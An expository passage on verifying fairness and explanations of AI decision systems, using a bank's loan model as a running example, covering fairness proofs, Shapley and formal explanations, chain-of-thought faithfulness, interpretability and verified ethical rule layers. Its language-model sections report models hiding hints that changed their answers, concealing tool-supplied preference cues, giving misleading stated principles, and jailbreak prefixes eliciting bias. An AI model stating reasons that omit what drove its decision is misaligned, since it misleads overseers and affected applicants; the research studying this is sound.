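Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hiring network. Applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5 and up to five years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same score and experience. Over the whole range, the output bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include the cut-off of zero, so they don't show whether each pair gets the same decision. For interview scores of 4 and 5, all the bounds are above zero, so the tool certifies those 12 pairs. After another split,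 it certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. Running the network on the remaining 12 pairs shows that it treats six of them unequally.

Splitting becomes expensive as the number of inputs grows. Halving each of 20 inputs just once produces more than a million regions.

### How large a network can they handle?

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks on four data sets, with a limit of 30 minutes for each network. The table shows the largest network for each data set.

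| Data set and protected attribute | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending data, race | 6 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 300 | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Adult census income, gender | 13 | 200 | 24.8% | 0% | 75.2% |
| German credit, age | 20 | 124 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |

The 10,000-neuron result is less impressive than it seems because the network had so few inputs to check. In the published figures for the COMPAS networks, each unequal pair accounts for 0.16% of the input range, which implies that the range held only about 625 pairs. Running the network 1,250 times would have checked them all. The German credit data allow more than 435 trillion possible applicants, too many to check individually, so a proof is more useful there. But the German network in the table was right only 69% of the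 time, and about 70% of the borrowers in that data set are good risks. The network may therefore give almost everyone the same answer, in which case it would be fair by this formula but wouldn't help a bank tell good risks from bad ones.

The percentages are also shares of possible inputs, not of people. Unless the verifier weights the regions by population, a region full of implausible applicants counts as much as one that contains half the bank's customers. FairQuant found at least one unequal pair in all 32 networks, so none of them satisfied the formula for every possible input.

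*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for two networks trained on the Adult census data, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the protected attribute could change, the tool verified 89% of the sampled cases for the smaller network and 87% for the larger, in under a second each. When the other inputs could also vary by up to 0.10, the rates fell to 22% and 27%, and the larger network took 99 seconds per case. Loose bounds may explain part of this fall, but part is unavoidable, because more applicants then have a near neighbour on the other side of the cut-off. The tool does not yet handle group fairness or attention, the mechanism most language models depend on.

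Searching for unequal pairs can be informative even when a complete proof isn't feasible. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes PyFair, which runs a network on actual inputs and uses a solver to choose the next ones. It found an unequal pair in 15 of 17 networks. In a separate experiment, retraining had reduced one network's measured bias from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, depending on the method. PyFair still found an unequal pair in every retrained version, though each search took more than four hours. Testing only a sample of inputs could easily have missed these remaining pairs.

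Verifying a network does not make it fairer, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out, so some researchers build fairness in. Ma and colleagues repair a trained network so that it provably gives the same decision to all similar applicants around each case in a chosen set. Beyond that set, they measured fairness but did not prove it. On average, the repair improved fairness by 95.93% on the full data sets and 93.16% over the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. *SMiLE* (2025) instead constrains the network's design so that a chosen fairness property holds over the entire input space.

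Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the question is easier. Every year, an international competition tests them on tasks such as proving that small changes to an image can't change the label a network gives it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

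None of the competition's published tasks concerned fairness, so its success rate doesn't apply to fairness proofs. An image task covers a small neighbourhood of one picture, but the fairness formula covers every applicant. If the bank ran an ordinary robustness verifier over the whole input range, the tool would try to prove that all applicants get the same decision. Joining two copies of the network solves this problem, and the competition's new file format can express properties that involve several runs of one network. Kim and colleagues tried the two-copy approach with α,β-CROWN. It found unequal pairs within seconds but didn't measure how much of the input range was fair.

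The competition also shows that software errors can make a verifier's answers unreliable. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the model rounds numbers, which can matter for an applicant very close to the cut-off. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

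### Proofs of group fairness

Proving that approval rates are similar requires knowing how common each kind of applicant is. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposed supplying these frequencies as a *population model*, a set of probabilities from which one could generate imaginary applicants. The assumptions about districts and incomes in the small case above are a population model.

FairSquare, an early tool presented in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), computes the probability of approval under such a model. It uses a constraint solver to fill the region of approved applicants with boxes that don't overlap, and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the bank uses the score without $a$, and $x$ and $y$ are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone with $x$ of at least 0.6 and $y$ of at least 0.5 is approved, which is 20% of applicants. Everyone below both values is refused, which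 is 30%. The approval rate is therefore between 20% and 70%. Smaller boxes fill the gaps and bring both bounds towards the true rate of 40%. Once the bounds for the two groups are tight enough, the tool can prove that the ratio of their approval rates is above or below 0.8.

FairSquare solved 32 of 39 problems, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. Several decision trees were unfair even though they never read the applicant's sex. The verdict depended on the population model. When the model treated an applicant's characteristics as independent of one another, every tree that FairSquare could decide was fair. When the model included correlations between characteristics, many of the verdicts were "unfair".

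FairSquare gives a logical guarantee that its verdict is right if the population model is right. VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), gives a statistical guarantee instead. It draws imaginary applicants from the population model until it has enough evidence for a verdict, with a small chance of error. Imaginary applicants are easy to generate, so VeriFair can draw enough of them to make that chance tiny. The bank no longer has to find thousands of real applicants, but a mistake in the population model can still make the verdict wrong.

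According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Boetius and colleagues in 2025 developed a method for neural networks that repeatedly splits the input range and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probabilities compared in group fairness.

### Certificates that allow for a changing population

A proof about today's applicants may not hold next year, but the bank can prove something about every population that is close enough to today's. Suppose it has a repaired model that approves 50% of group A and 46% of group B, a ratio of 0.92. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each group changes, neither approval rate can move by more than $\varepsilon$, so the worst possible ratio is

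$$\frac{0.46-\varepsilon}{0.50+\varepsilon}$$

This stays at or above 0.8 as long as $\varepsilon$ is no more than about 3.3%. If 10% of applicants in group B lost the ability to repay in a recession, the change would be too large for the certificate to apply. The model might still meet the limit, but the bank would have to test it again.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) develops bounds on how much a model's group fairness can change when the data shift, without assuming what causes the shift. Its examples include demographic and income data from American states, where changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a model trained on the earlier data less fair and less accurate. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) applies worst-case bounds to fairness audits using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the applicants' data would have to shift to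 turn one population into another.

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) instead certifies an upper limit on the model's loss, a measure of its errors, across all nearby populations in which the groups have equal base rates. If no such population lies within the chosen distance, the method can't produce a certificate. That could easily happen to the bank in the earlier example, where 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay.

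These certificates depend on uncertain inputs. The arithmetic from 3.3% to a ratio of 0.8 is certain, but the starting rates are usually estimated from a sample, and the limit on change is a judgement about the future.

### Certificates for language models

For language models, "certificate" usually refers to a statistical result. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, existing verifiers need a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep secret, and their bounds become too loose for large models. Second, there are about $10^{10{,}000}$ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some of them will almost certainly produce a biased answer. A claim that the model is never biased would therefore probably be false, even if someone could check it.

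Chaudhary and colleagues instead estimate how often a language model's answers are unbiased. Their method, LLMCert-B, takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, adds the same random prefix to each, and uses a separate bias detector to compare the model's answers. The prefix may be a string of random tokens or a variation on a known jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's safety training. The method repeats this with many independently drawn prefixes, then calculates a confidence interval for the probability that the detector finds no bias.

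If 50 out of 50 sets pass, the 95% interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. If 1,000 out of 1,000 pass, it starts at 99.6%. The interval applies only to prompts drawn the same way and to bias the detector can recognise. Testing the loan model on a sample of applicants gives the same kind of evidence. This is better than an ordinary benchmark score because it comes with a defined range of prompts and a measure of uncertainty. In the experiments, jailbreak prefixes easily brought out biased answers from leading models, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

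Two answers may also differ by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises tests that attribute every difference to the demographic attribute in the prompt. Some recent studies avoid the problem by using the same random choices for both prompts. The bank could also run each prompt twice and measure how often the detector wrongly reports bias between the two answers.

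In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a programming language for stating precisely which prompts a certificate covers. They consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable for language models in real use. They also combine statistical and firm guarantees in a test of privacy. For each prompt, a verifier calculates firm bounds on the probability that the model reveals a private email address, and random sampling covers the range of prompts. They conclude with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has at least a 24% chance of revealing the address under hostile prompts. The same combination could suit loan screening, where the answer is yes or no. The overall guarantee would still be statistical, because the prompts are a sample.

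### Are the assumptions right?

The most serious objection to proofs of fairness is that they may prove the wrong thing. The score without $a$ satisfies the individual formula but approves group B far less often. FairSquare can classify the same decision tree as fair or unfair depending on the population model. A bank that wants a favourable verdict could choose a formula its model satisfies or leave an inconvenient correlation out of the population model, and the word "proved" would make the result sound more authoritative than a test report.

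Supporters of verification can reply that every check of fairness depends on assumptions like these, and that a proof forces people to write them down. The population model is hidden in the choice of applicants in an ordinary test, but a proof states it as a list of probabilities. A critic who thinks that 40% of group B live in prosperous districts, not 20%, can change that figure and run the verifier again. *Fairness as a Program Property* suggests that a government agency could publish a population model based on census data, which every organisation, including the bank, would then have to use instead of choosing its own.

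This reply works well for the formula, which is short enough for a regulator or campaign group to read and dispute, but less well for the population model. A census describes residents, while the bank needs to know who applies for loans, and only the bank has good data on that. Someone would have to compare the population model with real applications, which brings back the sampling error and missing group labels that make ordinary tests difficult. A rejected applicant is also unlikely to rerun a verifier herself. An outside expert could do it for her, but only with access to the trained model or a way to check the proof without seeing the model.

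## Do explanations show how a model reached its decision?

A fairness proof covers every possible applicant, but a woman the bank has refused wants to know why. Under IEEE 7001, an answer to "why did you just do that?" has to be honest and relevant to the causes. For a model with a few dozen inputs, the bank can give an answer that it can check and sometimes prove, although the best-known explanation methods don't produce such answers. Language models explain themselves fluently, but their explanations often omit something that changed their answer.

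### One rule, several explanations

Explanation methods are easiest to judge on a model we already understand. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have a high income and either a good credit history or a guarantor. One applicant has all three, so the model approves her.

This rule is an *inherently interpretable model*, because people can read it and follow each step. Short decision trees and points-based scorecards are other examples. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that organisations often lose little or no accuracy by using such models. A bank that screens people on 20 numbers should take this argument seriously. The argument is less helpful if the model has to read free text, or if the scorecard has grown to hundreds of lines.

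Other methods are *post hoc*, meaning that they explain a finished model, often without looking inside it. LIME builds a simple approximation of the model around one applicant. It invents similar applicants, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the most similar applicants counting most. If all eight combinations of the three features count equally, the best fit to the bank's rule is

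$$-0.25 + 0.75 \times \text{income} + 0.25 \times \text{history} + 0.25 \times \text{guarantor}$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If only applicants who differ from her in at most one feature count, the best fit is income alone, because losing either the history or the guarantor would change nothing. LIME's weighting falls between these extremes, so the explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood someone chose.

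*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The method starts from the average decision, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and credits each feature with the change in the average. It then averages these credits over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

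$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the average decision when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary. Suppose every combination of features is equally common. The rule then approves 3/8 of all applicants, 3/4 of those with a high income, and half of those with a good history, a guarantor or both. It approves everyone with a high income and at least one of the other two. Income adds 3/8 in the two of six orders where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four, which averages to 11/24. History adds 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, 1/4 in the one where it comes second after income, and nothing in the other three, so its value is 1/12. The guarantor's value is the same.

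| Explanation of the approval | Income | History | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all combinations count equally | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum, at most one feature differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 11/24 (0.46) | 1/12 (0.08) | 1/12 (0.08) |

These rows are all calculated correctly, but the applicant can't learn from them that either a good history or a guarantor would have been enough, because a list with one number per feature can't express an "or".

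### Explanations with a guarantee

A *formal* or *abductive explanation* does keep the "or". It is a set of features $S$ that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are:

$$\forall x' \in X:\quad \big(x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. The approved applicant has two such sets, income with history and income with guarantor.

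The bank can find such a set with the verifiers that prove fairness. It starts with all three features and tries leaving each out in turn. The decision is still certain without history, so history is dropped. Leaving out either the guarantor or income as well would make the decision uncertain, so both stay. Starting with the guarantor would have produced the other set. A model with 20 inputs needs 20 proofs for each explanation, and each proof can take as long as a fairness proof. The resulting set may also contain most of the inputs, which would tell an applicant very little.

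Formal explanations give a precise test of which features mattered. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one irreducible set and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this test to show that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant feature can have a value of zero. Both can happen in the same decision, in which case the values point to the wrong feature. Better computation would not help, because these Shapley values are already exact.

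*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by the same researchers, describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. To see how this can happen, suppose a lending model approves everyone with a high income except people with three warning signs: a recent default, large debts and no steady job. It refuses a high-income applicant who has all three. The warning signs guarantee refusal at any income, so her income is irrelevant. Yet if every combination of features is equally common, income has a Shapley value of 17/64 and each warning sign has −15/64. A report that ranked features by absolute Shapley value would put income first.

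Defenders of Shapley values can point out that income's value is positive, so a careful report would say it counted in her favour. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that an irrelevant feature also plays no role in changing the decision, and this model would refuse her whether her income was high or low. The Shapley value correctly measures how much learning her income would shift a guess about the outcome, averaged over what else one might know. This is useful for studying a model but doesn't tell her why the bank refused her.

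*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings exist for rules with any number of yes-or-no inputs. It doesn't establish how common they are, so the bank can't tell from the proof whether its own model is affected.

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have reversed the decision. The bank can easily check it by running the model again with that change, but several counterfactuals may be true at once. Suppose a model approves people who earn at least €2,500 a month in one district and at least €2,000 everywhere else, and refuses a woman from that district who earns €2,200. The bank can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she earned €300 more. It would also have approved her at an address in another district, which would matter more to a regulator. If the bank always reported only the income, its explanations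 would be true, but applicants would never learn from them that the district affected the decision.

The formal explanation must include her district. Neither her income nor her district guarantees a refusal on its own, so the only irreducible set contains both.

### Do the methods agree, and do they help people find errors?

Explanation methods often disagree when applied to real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six popular methods on four real data sets and found frequent conflicts. Data scientists in the study mostly resolved these conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. A company can therefore try several methods and publish the explanation it likes best, much as it can search for a favourable fairness metric.

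*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these separate explanations with a single lasting record. The record contains readable rules that must match every observed decision the model has made, and its keepers revise the rules whenever they fail to match. An auditor could check such a record, and it would prevent the bank from giving incompatible accounts to different people. But Müller and colleagues don't claim that the model follows these rules, and they assume that the model stays fixed. If the bank retrained the model every month, it would have to recheck the rules each time.

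Experiments also suggest that explanations can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve how well the person and the system performed together. This fits the over-confidence that Kaur and colleagues found among users of explanation tools. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

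Even a true explanation may be a poor safeguard for a loan officer who reviews refusals. A model's owner can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading, so an auditor should check the owner's explanations before relying on them.

### Do language models state their real reasons?

If the bank screens applications with a language model, it can ask the model for its reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on something else, they must include every important cause, and they must be logically sound. The last condition is debatable, since a chain of thought could accurately record bad reasoning.

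Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in the question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on the same six kinds of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart,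 much less than the gap between the best and worst models.

Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, though part of the difference may be because final answers are usually much shorter. Either way, a bank that showed applicants only the final answer would be giving them the less complete account.

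How a model receives information also affects whether it discloses that information's influence on its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as that the user was politically conservative. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a document fetched by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to say they had decided to tailor it if the information came through a tool, and also if they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did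 not reliably increase disclosure.

A loan model would probably get most of its information through tools, from credit files and bank statements, so these results are cause for concern. But they may overstate the problem, because an explanation can be accurate without mentioning information that made no difference to the answer. Only 43% to 58% of the answers matched the preference, depending on the condition, and some would have matched anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of such matches by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information, but they couldn't eliminate them.

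Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, although less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in up to 13% of cases for models in commercial use, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Many loan decisions are simple enough for a model to make without written reasoning, so it may well have settled on a decision before it writes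 its reasons.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

An explanation can be incomplete and still be informative. If it is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. Another model predicts the first model's decisions on slightly altered cases, with and without its explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

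$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they score 0.3, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 altered cases about health, business and ethics. The explanations clearly helped, but between 5% and 15% of them misled every predictor.

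One misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so its decision depended on sex, which its stated principle did not mention. But when the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were no more common if the person in the altered case had a different sex or race, and were more common if the person had a different level of education.

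In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use experiments instead of asking the model to explain itself. Their software finds an odd response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the response recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. The software's summaries may be partly wrong, but anyone with access to the model can repeat the edits and count the results.

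The two groups disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The tasks differ, so both results may hold. Even if models have some self-knowledge, the bank gets firmer evidence about a refusal by testing the model on an edited application than from the model's explanation.

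A language model's answers and explanations vary by chance from run to run, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. If a bank removes an applicant's postcode and the model's decision changes once, the change may be due to chance. But if refusals fall from 26 in 30 runs to 3 in 30, the postcode almost certainly affected the decision.

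### Can researchers read the reasons inside the model?

Another approach, called *mechanistic interpretability*, is to examine the model's internal calculations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach. Researchers first identify features, the meaningful units that a model computes with, and then trace the circuits through which the features interact to produce an output.

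Examining a model's internal computation can reveal things that reading its text cannot. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining remembered patterns, such as the result of adding something near 36 to something near 60, with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

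Such work has usually required a second, trained model to find the features, because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to read than they seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the relevant parts of a calculation can be isolated using about as few neurons as trained features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

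In related work from Anthropic, reported in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

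Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is better evidence for a description than how plausible it sounds, although random text is an easy comparison.

A decision can be hard to understand even if every neuron in the model has a clear meaning. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for its predictions to stay nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each word or word-piece in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A single loan decision might depend on far fewer, but an applicant couldn't use even a list of 500. Winfield and colleagues had the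 same worry about systems whose parts can all be inspected.

So far, the tools have not helped much with "why" questions about ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or labelled features. None of them helped it judge whether an edit would change the model's response any better than it could by reading the conversation alone. One tool's output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour. The experiment didn't cover circuit tracing, which looks for such connections directly. The prospects are better for finding behaviour that someone has trained into a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor with this task.

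Interpretability methods can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, because of a statistical error, got what looked like a response to human emotions. Before an auditor accepts an internal explanation of the loan model, the bank should run the same method on an untrained copy and show that it finds nothing comparable.

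### What would count as an honest answer?

For a model with 20 numeric inputs, the bank could require every explanation of a refusal to list each input that, if changed alone, would have reversed the decision. The woman earning €2,200 would then learn about her district as well as her income. A tester could check this by taking 500 refusals, trying other values of each input, and counting the inputs that reversed a decision but were missing from its explanation.

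This requirement has a gap, because the list is empty when no single change would reverse the refusal. Under the first rule, for example, the low income of an applicant with no good history and no guarantor is sufficient reason to refuse her, and so is her lack of both a history and a guarantor. The formal explanations cover this case, and the bank should add them wherever a verifier can compute them. Shapley values and LIME can appear in the technical file under their own names, but the bank should not present them to the applicant as the reasons for her refusal.

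Even a formal explanation identifies inputs that guarantee the decision, not the steps the model took to reach it. For example, a program might check an applicant's credit history first and, if it is good, never look at the guarantor. A formal explanation could still cite the applicant's income and guarantor, because together they guarantee approval. This difference will rarely matter to an applicant, but it might matter to an accident investigator.

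If the bank uses a language model, it should treat the model's stated reason as a hypothesis. If that reason is an unstable income, the bank can rerun the application with a stable one, and then with a different name, sex and address, 30 times each. The reason passes if changing the income makes refusals much rarer and changing the other details doesn't. The bank can't test every combination of phrases in an application, so this test can reveal that the explanation left out a factor but can't rule that out.

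## Can ethical rules be verified if they are kept apart from the learned component?

Ethical rules can be verified if a separate program applies them and the learned component only supplies facts or proposes actions. A computer can then check the rule program in every situation that the program can distinguish. The proof does not cover the learned component, so its mistakes can still cause harm.

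Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the design to Arkin and colleagues, who built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It intercepted every proposal to use lethal force, expressed the evidence as logical statements, and vetoed the proposal if it broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. A bank could use the same design for loans. When the learned model proposed a refusal, a rule layer would send the application to a loan officer if the score was close to the cut-off or a document was missing.

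The rule layer is easy to check because it uses only a few yes-or-no facts. Three such facts make eight possible situations, and even 20 make about a million. The learned model takes in the whole application, which can vary in far more ways than anyone could test. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will obey a non-trivial set of duties. This result does not apply to a layer with a limited number of states, because a computer can check them all.

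### Model checking a care robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through an example with a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Their rules, called SLEEC rules after the initials in the title, have a trigger, a response and optional exceptions. Two of them concern emergencies:

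- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

The first check uses software to find conflicts between the rules. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict but also lets the robot call after one minute against the person's wishes. Another repair would keep the longer ban and make an exception for smoke. People have to choose between these repairs, because the software only finds the conflict.

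*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a second tool, which examines the rules as a set. It checks for conflicts, redundancies, harms that the rules fail to prevent, and useful behaviour that they rule out. For this robot, it found that the rules would never allow a call for help for an unconscious person, because that person cannot assent. The repaired rule requires assent only if the person is responsive. The robot must now detect responsiveness, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and using a learned model to check for a reply.

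The team then has to check that the robot's design obeys the rules, which is a job for a *model checker*. Suppose the checker tracks the minutes since a fall (none, or 0 to 4), the minutes since an alarm (none, or 0 to 2), whether the person assents, whether they respond and whether the robot has called. That makes 6 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 possible states, before counting the robot's other tasks. The checker proceeds as follows:

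1. It starts with no fall and no alarm.
2. It tries each event that could come next, such as a fall or the passing of a minute, and records the state that results.
3. It tests the rules in each new state. If one fails, it prints the events that led there.
4. When it reaches a state that it has already recorded, it goes back and tries another event.

Once no untried events remain, the checker has covered every sequence of events in the model, however long.

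In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker prints a sequence in which a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the task after three minutes and takes two more to get the person's assent and call, for a total of five minutes when the rule allows four.

### What researchers have proved

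In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published Ethan, a verified system for unmanned aircraft. Ethan normally follows plans its designers have already approved. If none is suitable, a planner generates new ones and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. Ethan then chooses between them using a ranked policy. According to Dennis and Fisher's summary, model checking proved that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every alternative is worse.

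*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier prototype in more detail. In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. More serious violations have higher numbers.

| Plan | What the plan puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | The aircraft itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
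| Continue straight on | An aircraft with people on board (4) |

The prototype turns left in one scenario, but the formal proof covered another, in which an intruder aircraft keeps approaching despite evasive action. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, each in 21 to 25 seconds over 54 states. Together, these properties show that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

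The proof assumes that the planner labels its plans correctly, that the designers know every context in advance and that only one context applies at a time. It also takes the ranking as given. The code printed for the brake scenario lists the four ranks in reverse, presumably by mistake, since the prototype turned left. An aircraft that used the printed ranks would continue towards the other aircraft, but a model checker could still prove that it always followed its policy.

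In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) verified a layer of ethical rules that ran on a real robot. A second robot stood in for a person walking towards danger. The rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying them second and self-preservation third. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, not because they are adequate.

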